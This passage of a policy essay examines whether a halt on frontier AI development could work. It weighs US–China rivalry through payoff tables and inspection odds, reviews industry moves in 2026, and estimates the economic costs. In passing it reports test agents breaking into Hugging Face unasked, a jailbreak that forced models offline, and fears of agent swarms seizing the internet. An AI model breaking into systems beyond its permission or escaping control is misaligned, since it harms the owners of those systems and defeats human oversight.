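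A unilateral halt would be even easier to abandon. The draft SAFE AI Act would allow, but not require, the regulator to limit the growth of capabilities, so a new president could loosen the limits without Congress changing the law.

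## The view that rivalry rules out a halt unless the major powers join

A president who wanted to loosen an American halt could always point out that China had not stopped. Many people think this is reason enough to rule out a halt by one country. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks a halt would make sense only if inspectors could verify it and China took part. Some people, including Steven Koonin, a former under secretary for science at the US Department of Energy, think the rivalry with China rules out a halt of any kind.

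### Koonin's three problems

*Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026), a Hoover Institution working paper, distinguishes the use of AI from its development. Governments can regulate use within their borders, and many already do in fields such as hiring and medical diagnosis. Development is harder to regulate because dozens of countries and hundreds of institutions do it, with published methods and chips that anyone can buy. Koonin's argument counts against a halt on training, but not against a country halting the deployment of a particular model at home.

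Koonin thinks a halt would be hard to verify because AI development leaves nothing distinctive for inspectors to find. Nuclear weapons need enrichment plants and reactors, which satellites can see. Biological weapons need much less infrastructure, but companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, and a state that vaccinated its own population before an attack would leave traces. From outside, a rented cluster training a 70-billion-parameter model looks like one running a weather forecast, and anyone can build such a model with "a credit card and a cloud account". Koonin adds that AI is also weakening the checks on biological weapons, because models can help design sequences that the screening databases might not recognise.

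This describes models well behind the frontier much better than frontier models. A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would occupy a very large data center for months, which would be hard to disguise as weather forecasting. Cloud companies also know who rents their chips, and governments can require them to ask what the chips are for. Koonin would be right about the frontier if better methods made it possible to train a dangerous model on a modest number of rented chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to happen eventually and try to work out when detection would fail, while Koonin writes as if it already had.

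The self-interest problem is that states stop keeping agreements when compliance becomes a burden. Koonin compares a halt with the Kyoto, Copenhagen and Paris agreements on greenhouse gases, after which countries withdrew, quietly revised their targets or let emissions rise. He thinks a halt on AI would be harder to sustain because a state that cheated would gain economically and also in intelligence, cyber operations and weapons, and the temptation would grow as AI became more decisive in war. He also expects democracies with open research to comply visibly, while compliance would be "optional" for authoritarian states.

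The climate comparison is weaker if, as supporters of a halt think, a country that lost control of its own AI would be among the first victims, because the damage from one country's emissions is slow and falls mostly on others. The inequality between democracies and authoritarian states also depends on how hard compliance is to verify. China would find it much harder to break a halt if American inspectors worked inside its data centers.

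The beneficial applications problem concerns domestic politics. Most countries gave up nuclear weapons without losing much that their voters could see. Giving up better AI means giving up better cancer diagnosis, faster drug development and higher crop yields, and Koonin expects doctors, farmers, software developers and eventually patients to object. He doubts that any administration could sustain a limit over their opposition, even under a treaty. He acknowledges that many Americans are uneasy about AI, but thinks they object to how companies use it and to its energy use, not to the country's place at the frontier. The September poll, in which most adults thought AI was developing too quickly, fits that reading poorly. The MIRI draft would also leave existing models running, so these groups would lose only improvements they had not yet seen, and people seldom fight as hard for those as for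 something they already use.

Instead of prevention, Koonin wants American AI companies to keep detailed safety records that a government body can inspect, and he wants the government to harden infrastructure against AI-enabled attacks. He wants the United States to stay at the frontier because he thinks that if capable AI is coming anyway, it matters who builds it. He would limit international agreements to narrow subjects, such as AI that designs biological weapons or helps attack nuclear command systems. He also wants public money for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, because progress there would make oversight easier. In proposing this, he concedes that at least one of his constraints could loosen.

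Ferguson (2026), another Hoover fellow, reached a very different conclusion in the same month. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, he describes two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. According to Koonin, Ferguson thinks these races are dangerous enough to justify a rapid US–China détente built on AI arms control.

### Amodei's condition

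Amodei objects to a unilateral halt, but he does want AI development to slow down, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gives two reasons. First, AI has been speeding up the building of its successors since roughly the summer, and he fears this could outpace the work of controlling them. Second, in July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had asked them to. He worries that a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

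Amodei proposes three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, which Anthropic has promised to do even if its competitors do not. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law gets in the way. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they can verify compliance. Amodei says explicitly that pacing does not mean halting training. In 2023 he thought a pause made little sense because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about their dangers, but he now believes that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk.

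*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) explains that Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only as much as American companies' lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party allows. If they slow down more, those projects could pull ahead, and he believes the party could then dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Anthropic had argued similarly in May that democracies must lead in AI and that export controls protect their large advantage in compute.

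In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November), Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that he believes people can build it safely. He said Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

Six days later he wrote on X that neither Anthropic nor the American AI industry should pause unilaterally, but that he would support a "truly global, verifiable pause that included China". He thought the chances of this were very low, particularly of keeping a pause going for long, "but we should try". International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026) quotes the post at length.

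The two statements are only partly consistent. A global pause would remove his first reason for calling a pause undesirable, because no authoritarian state would be building AI either, but it would not address the other two. His post therefore implies that rivalry with China was his main objection, and that he would accept a delay in the benefits if China accepted it too. He also seems to mean something weaker by "infeasible" than Koonin does, since someone who thought a pause impossible would have no reason to try it.

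Amodei thinks a global slowdown is more realistic. In his account, regulation slows companies in democracies, while export controls on chips, better security at AI companies and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) slow China enough to make this feasible. China also slows itself a little, because the Communist Party sees AI as a political threat, as it once saw the country's technology industry. The two governments also negotiate some restraint, such as hotlines for reporting incidents and a ban on the worst military uses. Most of the Chinese slowdown would happen without China's agreement.

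### Two payoff tables

Numbers make the disagreement between Koonin and the supporters of a halt easier to see. Suppose the United States and China each choose between halting and racing, without knowing what the other will do. In each cell below, the first number is the outcome's value to the United States and the second is its value to China. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

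| Prisoner's dilemma | China halts | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US halts | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| US races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China halts, the United States gets 4 by halting and 5 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 0 by halting and 1 by racing. Racing is better for the United States either way, and the same holds for China, so both race and get 1, although both would get 4 if both halted. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

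| Assurance game | China halts | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US halts | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| US races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The only change here is that racing alone is worth 3 instead of 5. The United States now does better by halting if China halts and by racing if China races, so its choice depends on what it expects China to do. If it thinks China will halt with probability p, halting is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p, so halting is better when p is above one half. If racing alone is worth T, halting is better when p exceeds 1/(5 − T). At T = 3.5, the United States would need to think the chance of China halting is above two-thirds. If T is 4 or more, halting is not better even if the United States is certain that China will halt.

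Koonin assumes the prisoner's dilemma. He in effect treats T, the temptation to defect, as already high, and he expects it to rise as AI becomes more useful in war. Most campaigners for a halt assume the assurance game, since they think a country that raced alone would probably build something it could not control, and so would gain much less than it hoped.

Amodei is harder to place because he prefers a mutual halt to a mutual race and racing to halting alone, and a government would have both preferences in either game. He gives reasons to think T is low when he writes about loss of control, but when he writes about China he assumes that whoever gets ahead can use AI to dominate everyone else, which makes T high. Bauschard calls this a contradiction, because the same systems seem to escape human control in one part of the essay and obey the Chinese state in another. Amodei could answer that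 both outcomes are possible and both are bad for the United States. But a Chinese government that took loss of control seriously would have less reason to race, and he gives little weight to that.

Bauschard also doubts that a lead in AI would be worth as much as Amodei supposes. A country can have the best model and still lack the factories, minerals, engineers and energy needed to turn it into drones, and its lead may vanish with the next release. If so, T is lower than it looks, and a halt is easier to agree on.

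### What inspection changes

In the assurance game, inspection works by making each government more confident that the other has halted, which leads it to halt too. In the prisoner's dilemma, a government does best by racing while the other halts, so inspection can help only if it allows the other side to respond to a violation.

Suppose inspectors catch a cheat with probability q, early enough for the honest side to start racing again. Cheating then yields 5 if undetected and 1 if caught, an average of 5 − 4q, which is less than the 4 from an honest mutual halt when q is above one quarter. At q = ½, cheating is worth 3, as in the assurance game. The honest side would also get 1 instead of 0 half the time if the other side cheated, so it should halt if it thinks the other side is more than one-third likely to do so. At q = 0.9, that threshold falls to about 4%.

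So inspectors would not have to be perfect to make a halt worth signing. Koonin thinks q is close to zero for AI, which would make a treaty futile. Choussat and Khoja would put it much higher, because they think auditors inside the companies could police a slowdown now.

The calculation depends heavily on catching the cheat early enough. If a secret project could gain a decisive lead before anyone noticed, the honest side would get 0 even if it were certain to find out later. The honest side must also be able to resume, and it may lose that ability during a long halt as its researchers find other work and its chips age. Measures that make a halt harder to break, such as dismantling large sites, also make the threat to resume less believable.

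### Halting alone

In both games, a country that halts while its rival races gets 0 instead of 1. Anyone who wants the United States to halt first therefore needs to show that the rival would follow or slow down, or that the United States could halt for a while without serious harm.

Amodei relies on the last of these, so the size of the American lead matters. Scher and colleagues put it at about six months and Finke at seven. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts it at two to three months, down from an earlier 12 to 14. On that estimate, Amodei's rule would allow democracies to slow down by perhaps ten weeks, but he wants a year or two. The gap narrowed while the United States was tightening its export controls, which is some reason to doubt that further controls would widen it again. It might have narrowed faster without them, though.

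Slowing American models might slow Chinese ones too. *America First*, an essay on Substack, points out a tension between two claims often made by people in the American industry, that China will overtake if the United States slows and that Chinese companies progress by copying public American models. The essay suggests that if the second claim is true, pacing by the United States alone might work nearly as well as a treaty, and much faster. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also argues that domestic pacing would slow China, and proposes starting at home and then expanding internationally.

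In the assurance game, suppose this effect makes halting alone worth 2 to the United States instead of 0. Halting then becomes its best choice whatever China does, because it gets 4 rather than 3 if China halts and 2 rather than 1 if China doesn't, so it would not need China's agreement.

Nobody knows how large the effect is. *America First* calls its own argument speculation, and notes that Chinese companies have invented several techniques that American ones now use. The effect would probably be strongest at the start of a halt and weaken as Chinese companies caught up with the last American models and had nothing left to copy. Amodei's crackdown on distillation also reduces the effect. If Chinese companies could no longer learn from American models, they would progress more slowly, but an American halt would not slow them further.

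Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sides with President Trump in opposing even a slowdown. Koonin calls a rule that slows Western development without slowing others equally "strategic abdication". Both assume that holding a lead is safe. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics warning that Chinese leaders who believed American companies were close to human-level AI might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort while they still could. If the report is right, racing alone is dangerous for the leading country too.

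The US government has already halted two of one company's models without waiting for China. In June, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #173*, it imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which forced Anthropic to shut both down. The stated cause was a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. The halt applied to deployment and not training, so the United States lost little of its lead. But the administration that acted alone was the one that most often cites China as a reason not to slow down.

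### A halt by two powers, and the countries outside it

Most people who want a halt want a mutual one. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* notes that even PauseAI, which it calls the most extreme organisation in this group, mainly asks for a treaty that China would sign too. The two payoff tables describe this case directly, and in them the prospects of a mutual halt depend on T and on inspection, but they leave out everyone else.

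Countries outside a US–China deal could keep training AI models, and the halt would make their work more valuable. Scher and colleagues think the next closest developer would need perhaps a couple of years to catch up. A bilateral halt could probably ignore third countries if it were shorter than that, but not if it were longer. Koonin also warns that an AI company that found supervision intolerable could move abroad or publish its models.

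But the United States and China could weaken a third country's incentive to race in a way that neither can weaken the other's. Almost every country depends on chips that a few firms make in a few places, and most trade heavily with both powers. Koonin writes that nuclear nonproliferation succeeded only where the United States and its allies kept up pressure on particular states. He means this as a warning, but a bilateral halt would hold in much the same way, with China applying pressure too. His stronger objection is that countries have got round export controls by buying through third countries and developing their own technology, and they would have years to do so.

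A global halt needs confidence in more governments. If a halt lasts only when every member complies, and each member is 90% likely to comply, a halt with six members has a 53% chance of lasting. With seven members the chance is 48%, just below what the assurance game requires. This overstates the difficulty, because cheating by a country with few chips would not leave the others with a payoff of 0. Only countries that could reach the frontier before the halt ended should count. There may be only two of these for a one-year halt, but the number rises as the halt gets longer or methods improve.

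That gives some reason to start with two and add the rest later. *America First* uses the World Trade Organization as an example of how badly large negotiations can work. Others want to begin with a larger group. *Anthropic CEO：除非全球一起暂停AI研发，否则我们也不停* (杨, 2026), on the Chinese technology site DoNews, reports that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use Britain's G20 presidency next year to negotiate a global AI safety regime, an idea Amodei supports.

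### How the offer looks from Beijing

Two days after Amodei published his September essay, the Chinese foreign ministry dismissed calls like his as "fearmongering". China's commerce ministry also responded, and Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, partly explains why. Amodei had asked the industry to slow down, but in the same essay he also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chip-making equipment, and to stop smuggling and remote access to data centers abroad.

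Chinese officials discuss AI governance largely in terms of equal rights to development. China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative states that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, and it opposes exclusive groups that hold others back. Chinese leaders have also warned against "new historical injustices" in AI. On this view, a joint slowdown would make the present ranking permanent if one side kept its advantage in chips.

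The payoff tables treat the two countries as identical, a simplification that is most misleading here. A halt would keep the United States ahead, so it may be worth less to China than to the United States. Suppose China values a mutual halt at 2, with its other payoffs as in the assurance game. Racing is then better for China whatever the United States does, because China gets 3 instead of 2 if the United States halts, and 1 instead of 0 if it races. China would then have no reason to sign, even if the United States were sincere and the inspectors excellent.

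Better terms might solve that problem, but inspection would not. The MIRI draft already gives China an equal say in running the halt. An agreement could also relax export controls on chips that stay under inspection, or share the benefits of existing models. Each of these would make a halt more attractive to Beijing, but would require Washington to give up something Amodei wants to keep. His plan for slowing down without China's agreement therefore makes that agreement harder to get.

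Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, think Beijing's reaction probably reflected geopolitics rather than a permanent position. They think it may change as Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. In the tables, such evidence would lower the value of racing alone for China. Unlike an American argument, it would also come from a source that Chinese leaders trust.

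### The record of 2026

In February, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause alone if necessary. *美中AI競賽白熱化！Anthropic執行長喊話全球暫停開發 唯開出1前提* (2026), from the Taiwanese broadcaster 三立新聞網, reports that competitive pressure had led the company to adjust its safety floor. In November, the Center for AI Safety cited the decision to drop the commitments in a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*.

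On 28 July, staff at the leading companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked Washington to back international work on the technical methods and rules that governments would need to slow automated AI development if that ever became necessary. It did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatories, and Fortune (2026) named Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among them. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), agreement was growing that a slowdown might be necessary, but no company could risk slowing down alone.

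By early September Pachocki had gone further, saying that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common (Sloan 2026, *Pacing consensus*). Amodei's essay followed on 12 September, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk welcomed it.

Neither government did. Besides Beijing's reply, Leicht and Singer reported that Trump had indicated no interest in pacing and that Congress seemed unlikely to act in time. Later that month, Trump received the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, on a state visit to Washington. Amodei's second essay cites a White House fact sheet on the visit and welcomes the incident reporting hotline with China and the encouragement of further cooperation it describes. A hotline lets governments warn each other about accidents but does not limit what either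 may train. The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, but in early December Amodei still thought it very unlikely that China would join a pause.

The companies began to act on their own. On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had put off pre-training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help build the next one. Amodei has proposed legislation that would make a similar wait compulsory, at 60 to 90 days.

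On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* reports that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

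Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures on perplexity and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought that using it would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which can make a model much more capable without improving its perplexity. The two companies were arguing about how to measure a limit, and neither had agreed to adopt a limit. Leicht and Singer had said in September that the industry would first need a shared standard, which it still lacked.

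### Whether the companies could simply stop

Some critics think that talk of races and dilemmas makes an ordinary decision sound inevitable. In April Katja Grace of AI Impacts pointed out that four of the people who seem unable to stop the arms race are Altman, Musk, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, all of whom say that AI poses a huge risk. She asked whether anyone really believed that these four could not arrange a mutual pause if they decided to. She asked the same about a pause that included China's leader, and implied that they could contact him.

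There are obstacles to what she suggests. Leicht and Singer mention that the president may be able to use antitrust law against industry coordination, and that a single major company outside the agreement would leave almost as much risk. Some forms of coordination would need government support, as Amodei also says. But companies don't need anyone's permission to stop individually, and Anthropic's delay shows that a company can postpone a training run when it thinks it should. Amodei has promised to stop if he comes to think AI cannot be built safely, and he set no condition about China. Anthropic's leaders could therefore choose a halt, but they currently judge that it would be a mistake.

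Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to leaving that judgement to them. He thinks nothing about the future of AI is inevitable and that regulation can change companies' incentives. But he notes that when Amodei called for everyone to slow down, his company was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell its shares to the public. A limit on every company's pace would favour the one in the lead. Amodei may still be right about the danger, but his company's interest in a slowdown is a reason for governments to set the limit themselves.

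Amodei's strategy is for Anthropic to compete at the frontier and get other companies to copy its safety practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that this also pushes them to race towards superintelligence, and that even the best of those practices are woefully inadequate. He does agree with Amodei that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China.

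A government can fine a company that races while the others hold back, but no one has comparable power over governments. Such a fine lowers T directly and ends the dilemma between American companies without any negotiation with Beijing. Only the dilemma between the two countries would remain.

### How far positions moved

In February Anthropic was withdrawing its promise to halt alone. By December Amodei was publicly supporting a global pause that he had called infeasible six days earlier. Over the same period, the heads of the main American companies went from competing without limits to disagreeing about how to measure a limit. Their views changed this much after one summer's events, so rivalry was not a fixed barrier to a halt.

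However, a promise to halt if everyone else verifiably does so requires nothing of whoever makes it until everyone else agrees. A company or country in a prisoner's dilemma would make that promise as readily as one in an assurance game, so it is weak evidence of which game they are in. Anthropic moved away from promising to halt alone, which would require a sacrifice, and Amodei repeated in December that such a halt should not happen. The steps the company took by itself were small. Six weeks is less than even the Asia Society's estimate of the American lead, so it is allowed under Amodei's rule.

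Governments moved less. Washington and Beijing went from rejecting a slowdown to setting up a hotline within weeks, which is quick for diplomacy. But the hotline is the kind of narrow agreement that Koonin recommends, and neither government has yet accepted a limit that would require any sacrifice. His claim that states keep only agreements that require little sacrifice has not been disproved in 2026, mostly because nobody has tested it with a more demanding one.

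Joint work on verification would be an easier test of Koonin's account. IFP recommends that countries with national AI institutes build the technical capacity for verification together, which would need no treaty and would commit nobody to a halt. If China declined even that while Washington was offering to relax its export controls, Koonin's account would look much stronger. If China accepted, the two governments would start to learn how likely they were to catch each other cheating. On the numbers above, a halt begins to make sense when the chance of catching a cheat in time reaches one in four.

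## Whether the economic cost makes a halt impossible or only expensive

Even if two governments could catch each other cheating, a halt would still have an economic cost. Some people think that cost is already too high, because companies have invested and borrowed on the assumption that AI will keep improving. The blogger felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, wants governments to prepare for a slowdown but warns that too strict a cap could "decimate the industry". Others reply that governments have accepted enormous losses when they feared something worse, as in the lockdowns of 2020.

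The economic cost of a halt depends heavily on what stops. Halting training leaves today's services on sale but removes the growth that investors have paid for, while halting inference removes the services themselves.

### What a leading company uses its chips for

Anthropic published detailed accounts in October as it prepared to sell shares to the public. It spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, mostly on research and development and less than a third on serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). For 2025, Epoch AI had estimated $4.1 billion for research and training and $2.7 billion for inference, which would put the share spent on serving customers at about 40%.

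Anthropic's revenue in the same half-year was $16.3 billion, so it earned at least $5.50 for each dollar of compute that served customers. Including research compute, it earned $2.08 per dollar in the June quarter, up from about 40 cents in early 2025, as Lorica (2026) calculates in *Anthropic's IPO*. A company that could only sell its existing models would therefore look very profitable at first. Its sales might even grow, because demand for AI output is growing much faster than the supply of chips to produce it, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), and chips previously used for research could serve customers instead.

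Those profits would last only if customers stayed. No rival could win customers over with a better model if every company stopped at once, but foreign companies could catch up and undercut American ones if only the American ones stopped. The best openly published models were about four months behind the leading closed ones in the spring, and Anthropic's price cuts and discounts already cost it about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters.

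The cost also depends on how much research the halt forbids. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and only about 10% of that went to the final training runs of released models, according to Epoch AI. A ban on only very large runs would leave most researchers at work. The MIRI draft treaty restricts research too, so it would interrupt far more work. Anthropic spent $9.74 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026, which R&D World found was more than Merck, Pfizer or Eli Lilly spent. Some staff could move to safety work or permitted applications such as drug discovery.

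### What investors have paid for

Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. The company has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on compute and infrastructure, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. These commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

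Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter and blamed it mainly on compute bought at short notice, which costs much more than compute under long contracts. Long contracts are harder to escape, however. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that the company must pay its suppliers while its customers can leave at any time. If its compute commitments were spread evenly over ten years, a period chosen only for illustration, they would cost about $90 billion a year, against current revenue of $68 billion a year. At the end of September, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, which would cover that gap for several years but not the cost of running the company. Unless revenue grew, it would have to renegotiate or default.

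Revenue might still grow during a halt on training, because many businesses have barely begun to use existing models, but investors were expecting much more than that. Press reports put the planned value of Anthropic's shares at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion (The Straits Times, *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO*, 2026). That is 150 to 200 times its annualized third-quarter operating profit, even excluding stock-based pay and one-off charitable charges. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the core of Anthropic's business plan as using AI to build better AI, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. A strict halt would forbid that plan, so it could be ruinous for the company's shareholders.

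Whether a halt would be ruinous for a country is a separate question. The largest cloud companies expected to invest nearly $700 billion in 2026, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). That is a little over 2% of American output, though they spend some of it abroad. Epoch AI found that by June such spending had quadrupled since GPT-4's release. It also estimates that the leading AI developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, so some of this spending would continue during a halt.

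The investment has also supported economic growth. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software, a category wider than AI, made up about 4% of American output in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of the growth in output. He thought that without the AI boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices would have let other industries grow more, perhaps making up about half of the lost growth. Other industries would similarly offset some of the losses from a halt, but workers and money would take time to move to them.

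A fall in share prices could do more damage than the lost investment. In January 2026 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated that a moderate fall in AI shares, with tighter credit, would cut world growth by about 0.4 percentage points. In October 2025 Gita Gopinath, formerly the IMF's second-in-command, estimated that a crash on the scale of the dot-com crash would cost American households over $20 trillion and cut American growth by about two percentage points. Neither estimate was about a halt. If governments allowed existing models to keep running, AI companies would still have a large business, which many dot-com companies never had. But a halt could hit every AI company on the same day.

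The risk to lenders is growing. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that investment by five large technology companies was on course to exceed what their operations brought in by the third quarter of 2026. They would then have to draw on savings or raise money from outside. AI developers need outside money too. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026) says the largest are planning infrastructure that costs far more than they earn.

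Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* treats the same borrowing as a reason to slow down. It concedes that a slowdown would probably cause a stock market correction, but argues that a managed one now would be better than an unmanaged one after the credit bubble has grown. This is a good argument only if a crash is coming anyway. Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute has risen fivefold, which suggests that at least some of the investment will pay off. But Anthropic's growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, which gives investors some reason to worry.

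The losses would fall mostly on the United States. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI, so a halt would cost Chinese investors less.

### What users would lose

A halt on inference would hurt users directly. Anthropic's customers paid $17 billion in three months for services they presumably valued at more than that, so the revenue understates their loss. A sudden withdrawal would cost still more, because businesses would have to find people to do work they had reorganised around AI. Governments would bear this cost too if they had to fall back on switching off the chips while inspectors watched.

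The cost of a halt could be much larger in two years. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped for AI chips through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents based on frontier models at the same time. The upper figure is about the size of the American labour force. These figures measure capacity, not use, and an agent does not simply replace a worker, but a government that switched the chips off in 2028 might remove a large part of the economy's labour.

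Barnett classifies society's dependence on AI as difficult to reverse, and recommends allowing inference on existing models partly for this reason. A halt on training therefore costs much less than a halt on inference, if governments order it before anyone has trained a model too dangerous to run.

### How alarm changes what is affordable

Whether governments would pay for a halt depends on what they think they are buying. Let L be the total cost of the halt, D the damage that a catastrophe would do, and p the amount by which the halt lowers the chance of that catastrophe. The halt is worth its cost if

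p × D > L.

Suppose that a five-year halt cost the world 10% of one year's output, and that a catastrophe would be as bad as losing 20 years of output. The halt would then be worth its cost if it lowered the probability of catastrophe by more than 0.5 percentage points. Even if two officials agreed on these economic figures, one who thought the halt would lower the probability by 0.1 points would think it far too expensive, while one who thought it would lower it by 5 points would think it worth ten times the cost. A frightening accident could change the first official's mind by raising their estimate of how much the halt would reduce the risk, even if the halt cost just as much.

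The cost should include the delayed benefits of better AI. If AI progress would have added one percentage point to growth each year, output would be 1% lower in the first year of the halt and 5% lower in the fifth, which adds up to 15% of one year's output. The halt would then need to lower the risk by at least 1.25 points. Some of the loss would be temporary, because researchers would have better chips and methods waiting when the halt ended. felipecalerof calls this an "overhang". It would shorten the economic delay, but it could also make progress dangerously fast once the limits were lifted.

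The formula leaves out a government's ability to raise the money. A state that nobody will lend to can't afford a halt, however frightened its leaders are. The United States and China are unlikely to be in that position, but smaller countries whose pension funds hold many AI shares might need help paying for a halt.

### The lockdowns of 2020

In early 2020 governments closed much of their economies within weeks. In January 2021 the IMF projected that world output from 2020 to 2025 would be $22 trillion lower in total than forecast before the pandemic, a loss of about a quarter of one year's output. If the big technology companies cut their investment by $700 billion a year for five years and nothing replaced it, the direct loss would be $3.5 trillion. This leaves out a share crash, the effects on suppliers and the lost benefits of better AI, any of which could be larger. Still, the direct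 loss alone would be well below what governments have already endured.

However, the IMF's $22 trillion figure overstates the losses that governments chose, because much of that sum would have been lost anyway. People stayed at home out of fear as well as under orders, and the IMF found in October 2020 that voluntary distancing had contributed nearly as much to the recession as lockdowns had. A halt on AI would probably be different. Customers and investors would keep spending unless someone stopped them, so voters could blame the government for almost the whole cost.

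Leaders in 2020 also faced a visible danger, with hospitals filling up and governments publishing the number of deaths every day. The case for a halt on AI rests mainly on forecasts, which experts dispute, and on incidents that have so far done limited harm. Most governments expected their first lockdowns to last weeks, and many eased them within months while the virus was still spreading. The halt in the MIRI draft might have to last for decades. A lockdown protected the country that ordered it, whatever its neighbours did, whereas a country that halts AI alone may lose its position and remain exposed to the danger.

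In other respects, a halt on training would be easier to bear than the lockdowns were. The lockdowns closed schools and shops and kept families apart, while most people would lose nothing they already had if companies stopped training new models. The first losses would fall on a few companies, their investors and their suppliers. A halt on inference would be much more like a lockdown, because it would take away services people already use.

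The precedent is good evidence that a government can accept very large economic losses at short notice once it is convinced of the danger, but much weaker evidence that a government would do so based on a forecast, or keep doing so for ten years.

### How costs weaken a halt

People who expect to lose money will try to prevent a halt. If a halt would halve the value of a $1.5 trillion company, lobbying that made the halt even a tenth of a percentage point less likely would be worth $750 million to its shareholders. Barnett adds that leaders of AI companies tend to believe in the benefits of advanced AI, so they may oppose a halt sincerely. The companies could also use their own models to persuade the public, and Barnett cites one company that apparently funded an AI-generated news site to discredit its critics.

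Barnett thinks the influence of AI companies would be easier to reverse than public dependence on AI. A government can restrict lobbying, but it can't quickly retrain a hospital's staff to work without a tool they have used for years. People who lose their jobs to AI may support restrictions, and Barnett expects this to offset some of the support for AI that its benefits create.

The same money would reward anyone who broke the halt. While every other company was still selling models from the year the halt began, a violator with a better one could take much of the market. A fine would do little to deter this, because at its third-quarter rate Anthropic earns $1 billion in less than six days. A serious penalty would probably have to include taking away the violator's chips or licence to operate, or imprisoning those responsible.

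The temptation to cheat would grow during the halt. If methods kept improving threefold a year, then after three years a violator would need only 1/27 as much compute to get the same result. It would gain more from cheating and need fewer chips to do it. For this reason, felipecalerof wants governments to keep the overhang small, and warns that a large one could eventually make enforcement infeasible. Limits on research would slow the overhang's growth but add to the cost of the halt.

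### Paying the losers

A government could try to buy off the opposition. The United States spent about $4.6 trillion on pandemic relief, including loans to businesses that it later forgave. Anthropic's commitments of $895 billion are about a fifth of that, and a government would not need to cover all of them, because much of the computing capacity could still serve customers. Governments might also let companies cancel contracts for chips and buildings they no longer needed, although suppliers would then bear the loss.

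Compensating shareholders for growth they had only hoped for would be far more expensive and much harder to defend. It would also encourage recklessness, because companies that expected governments to cover their losses would have less reason to avoid contracts that depend on rapid progress. Each new contract would make a later halt more expensive. A government that wanted to keep the option of a halt could say now that it would protect workers and lenders but not shareholders.

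Phasing in a halt would give companies time to adjust. Germany's 2020 law on ending coal power set a final date of 2038 and provided €4.35 billion for the companies that ran its lignite plants. Eighteen years would be far too long for people who expect dangerous AI within a few years. Advance notice would also encourage companies to do as much training as they could before the deadline. A short phase-in would reduce these problems but give companies less time to adjust.

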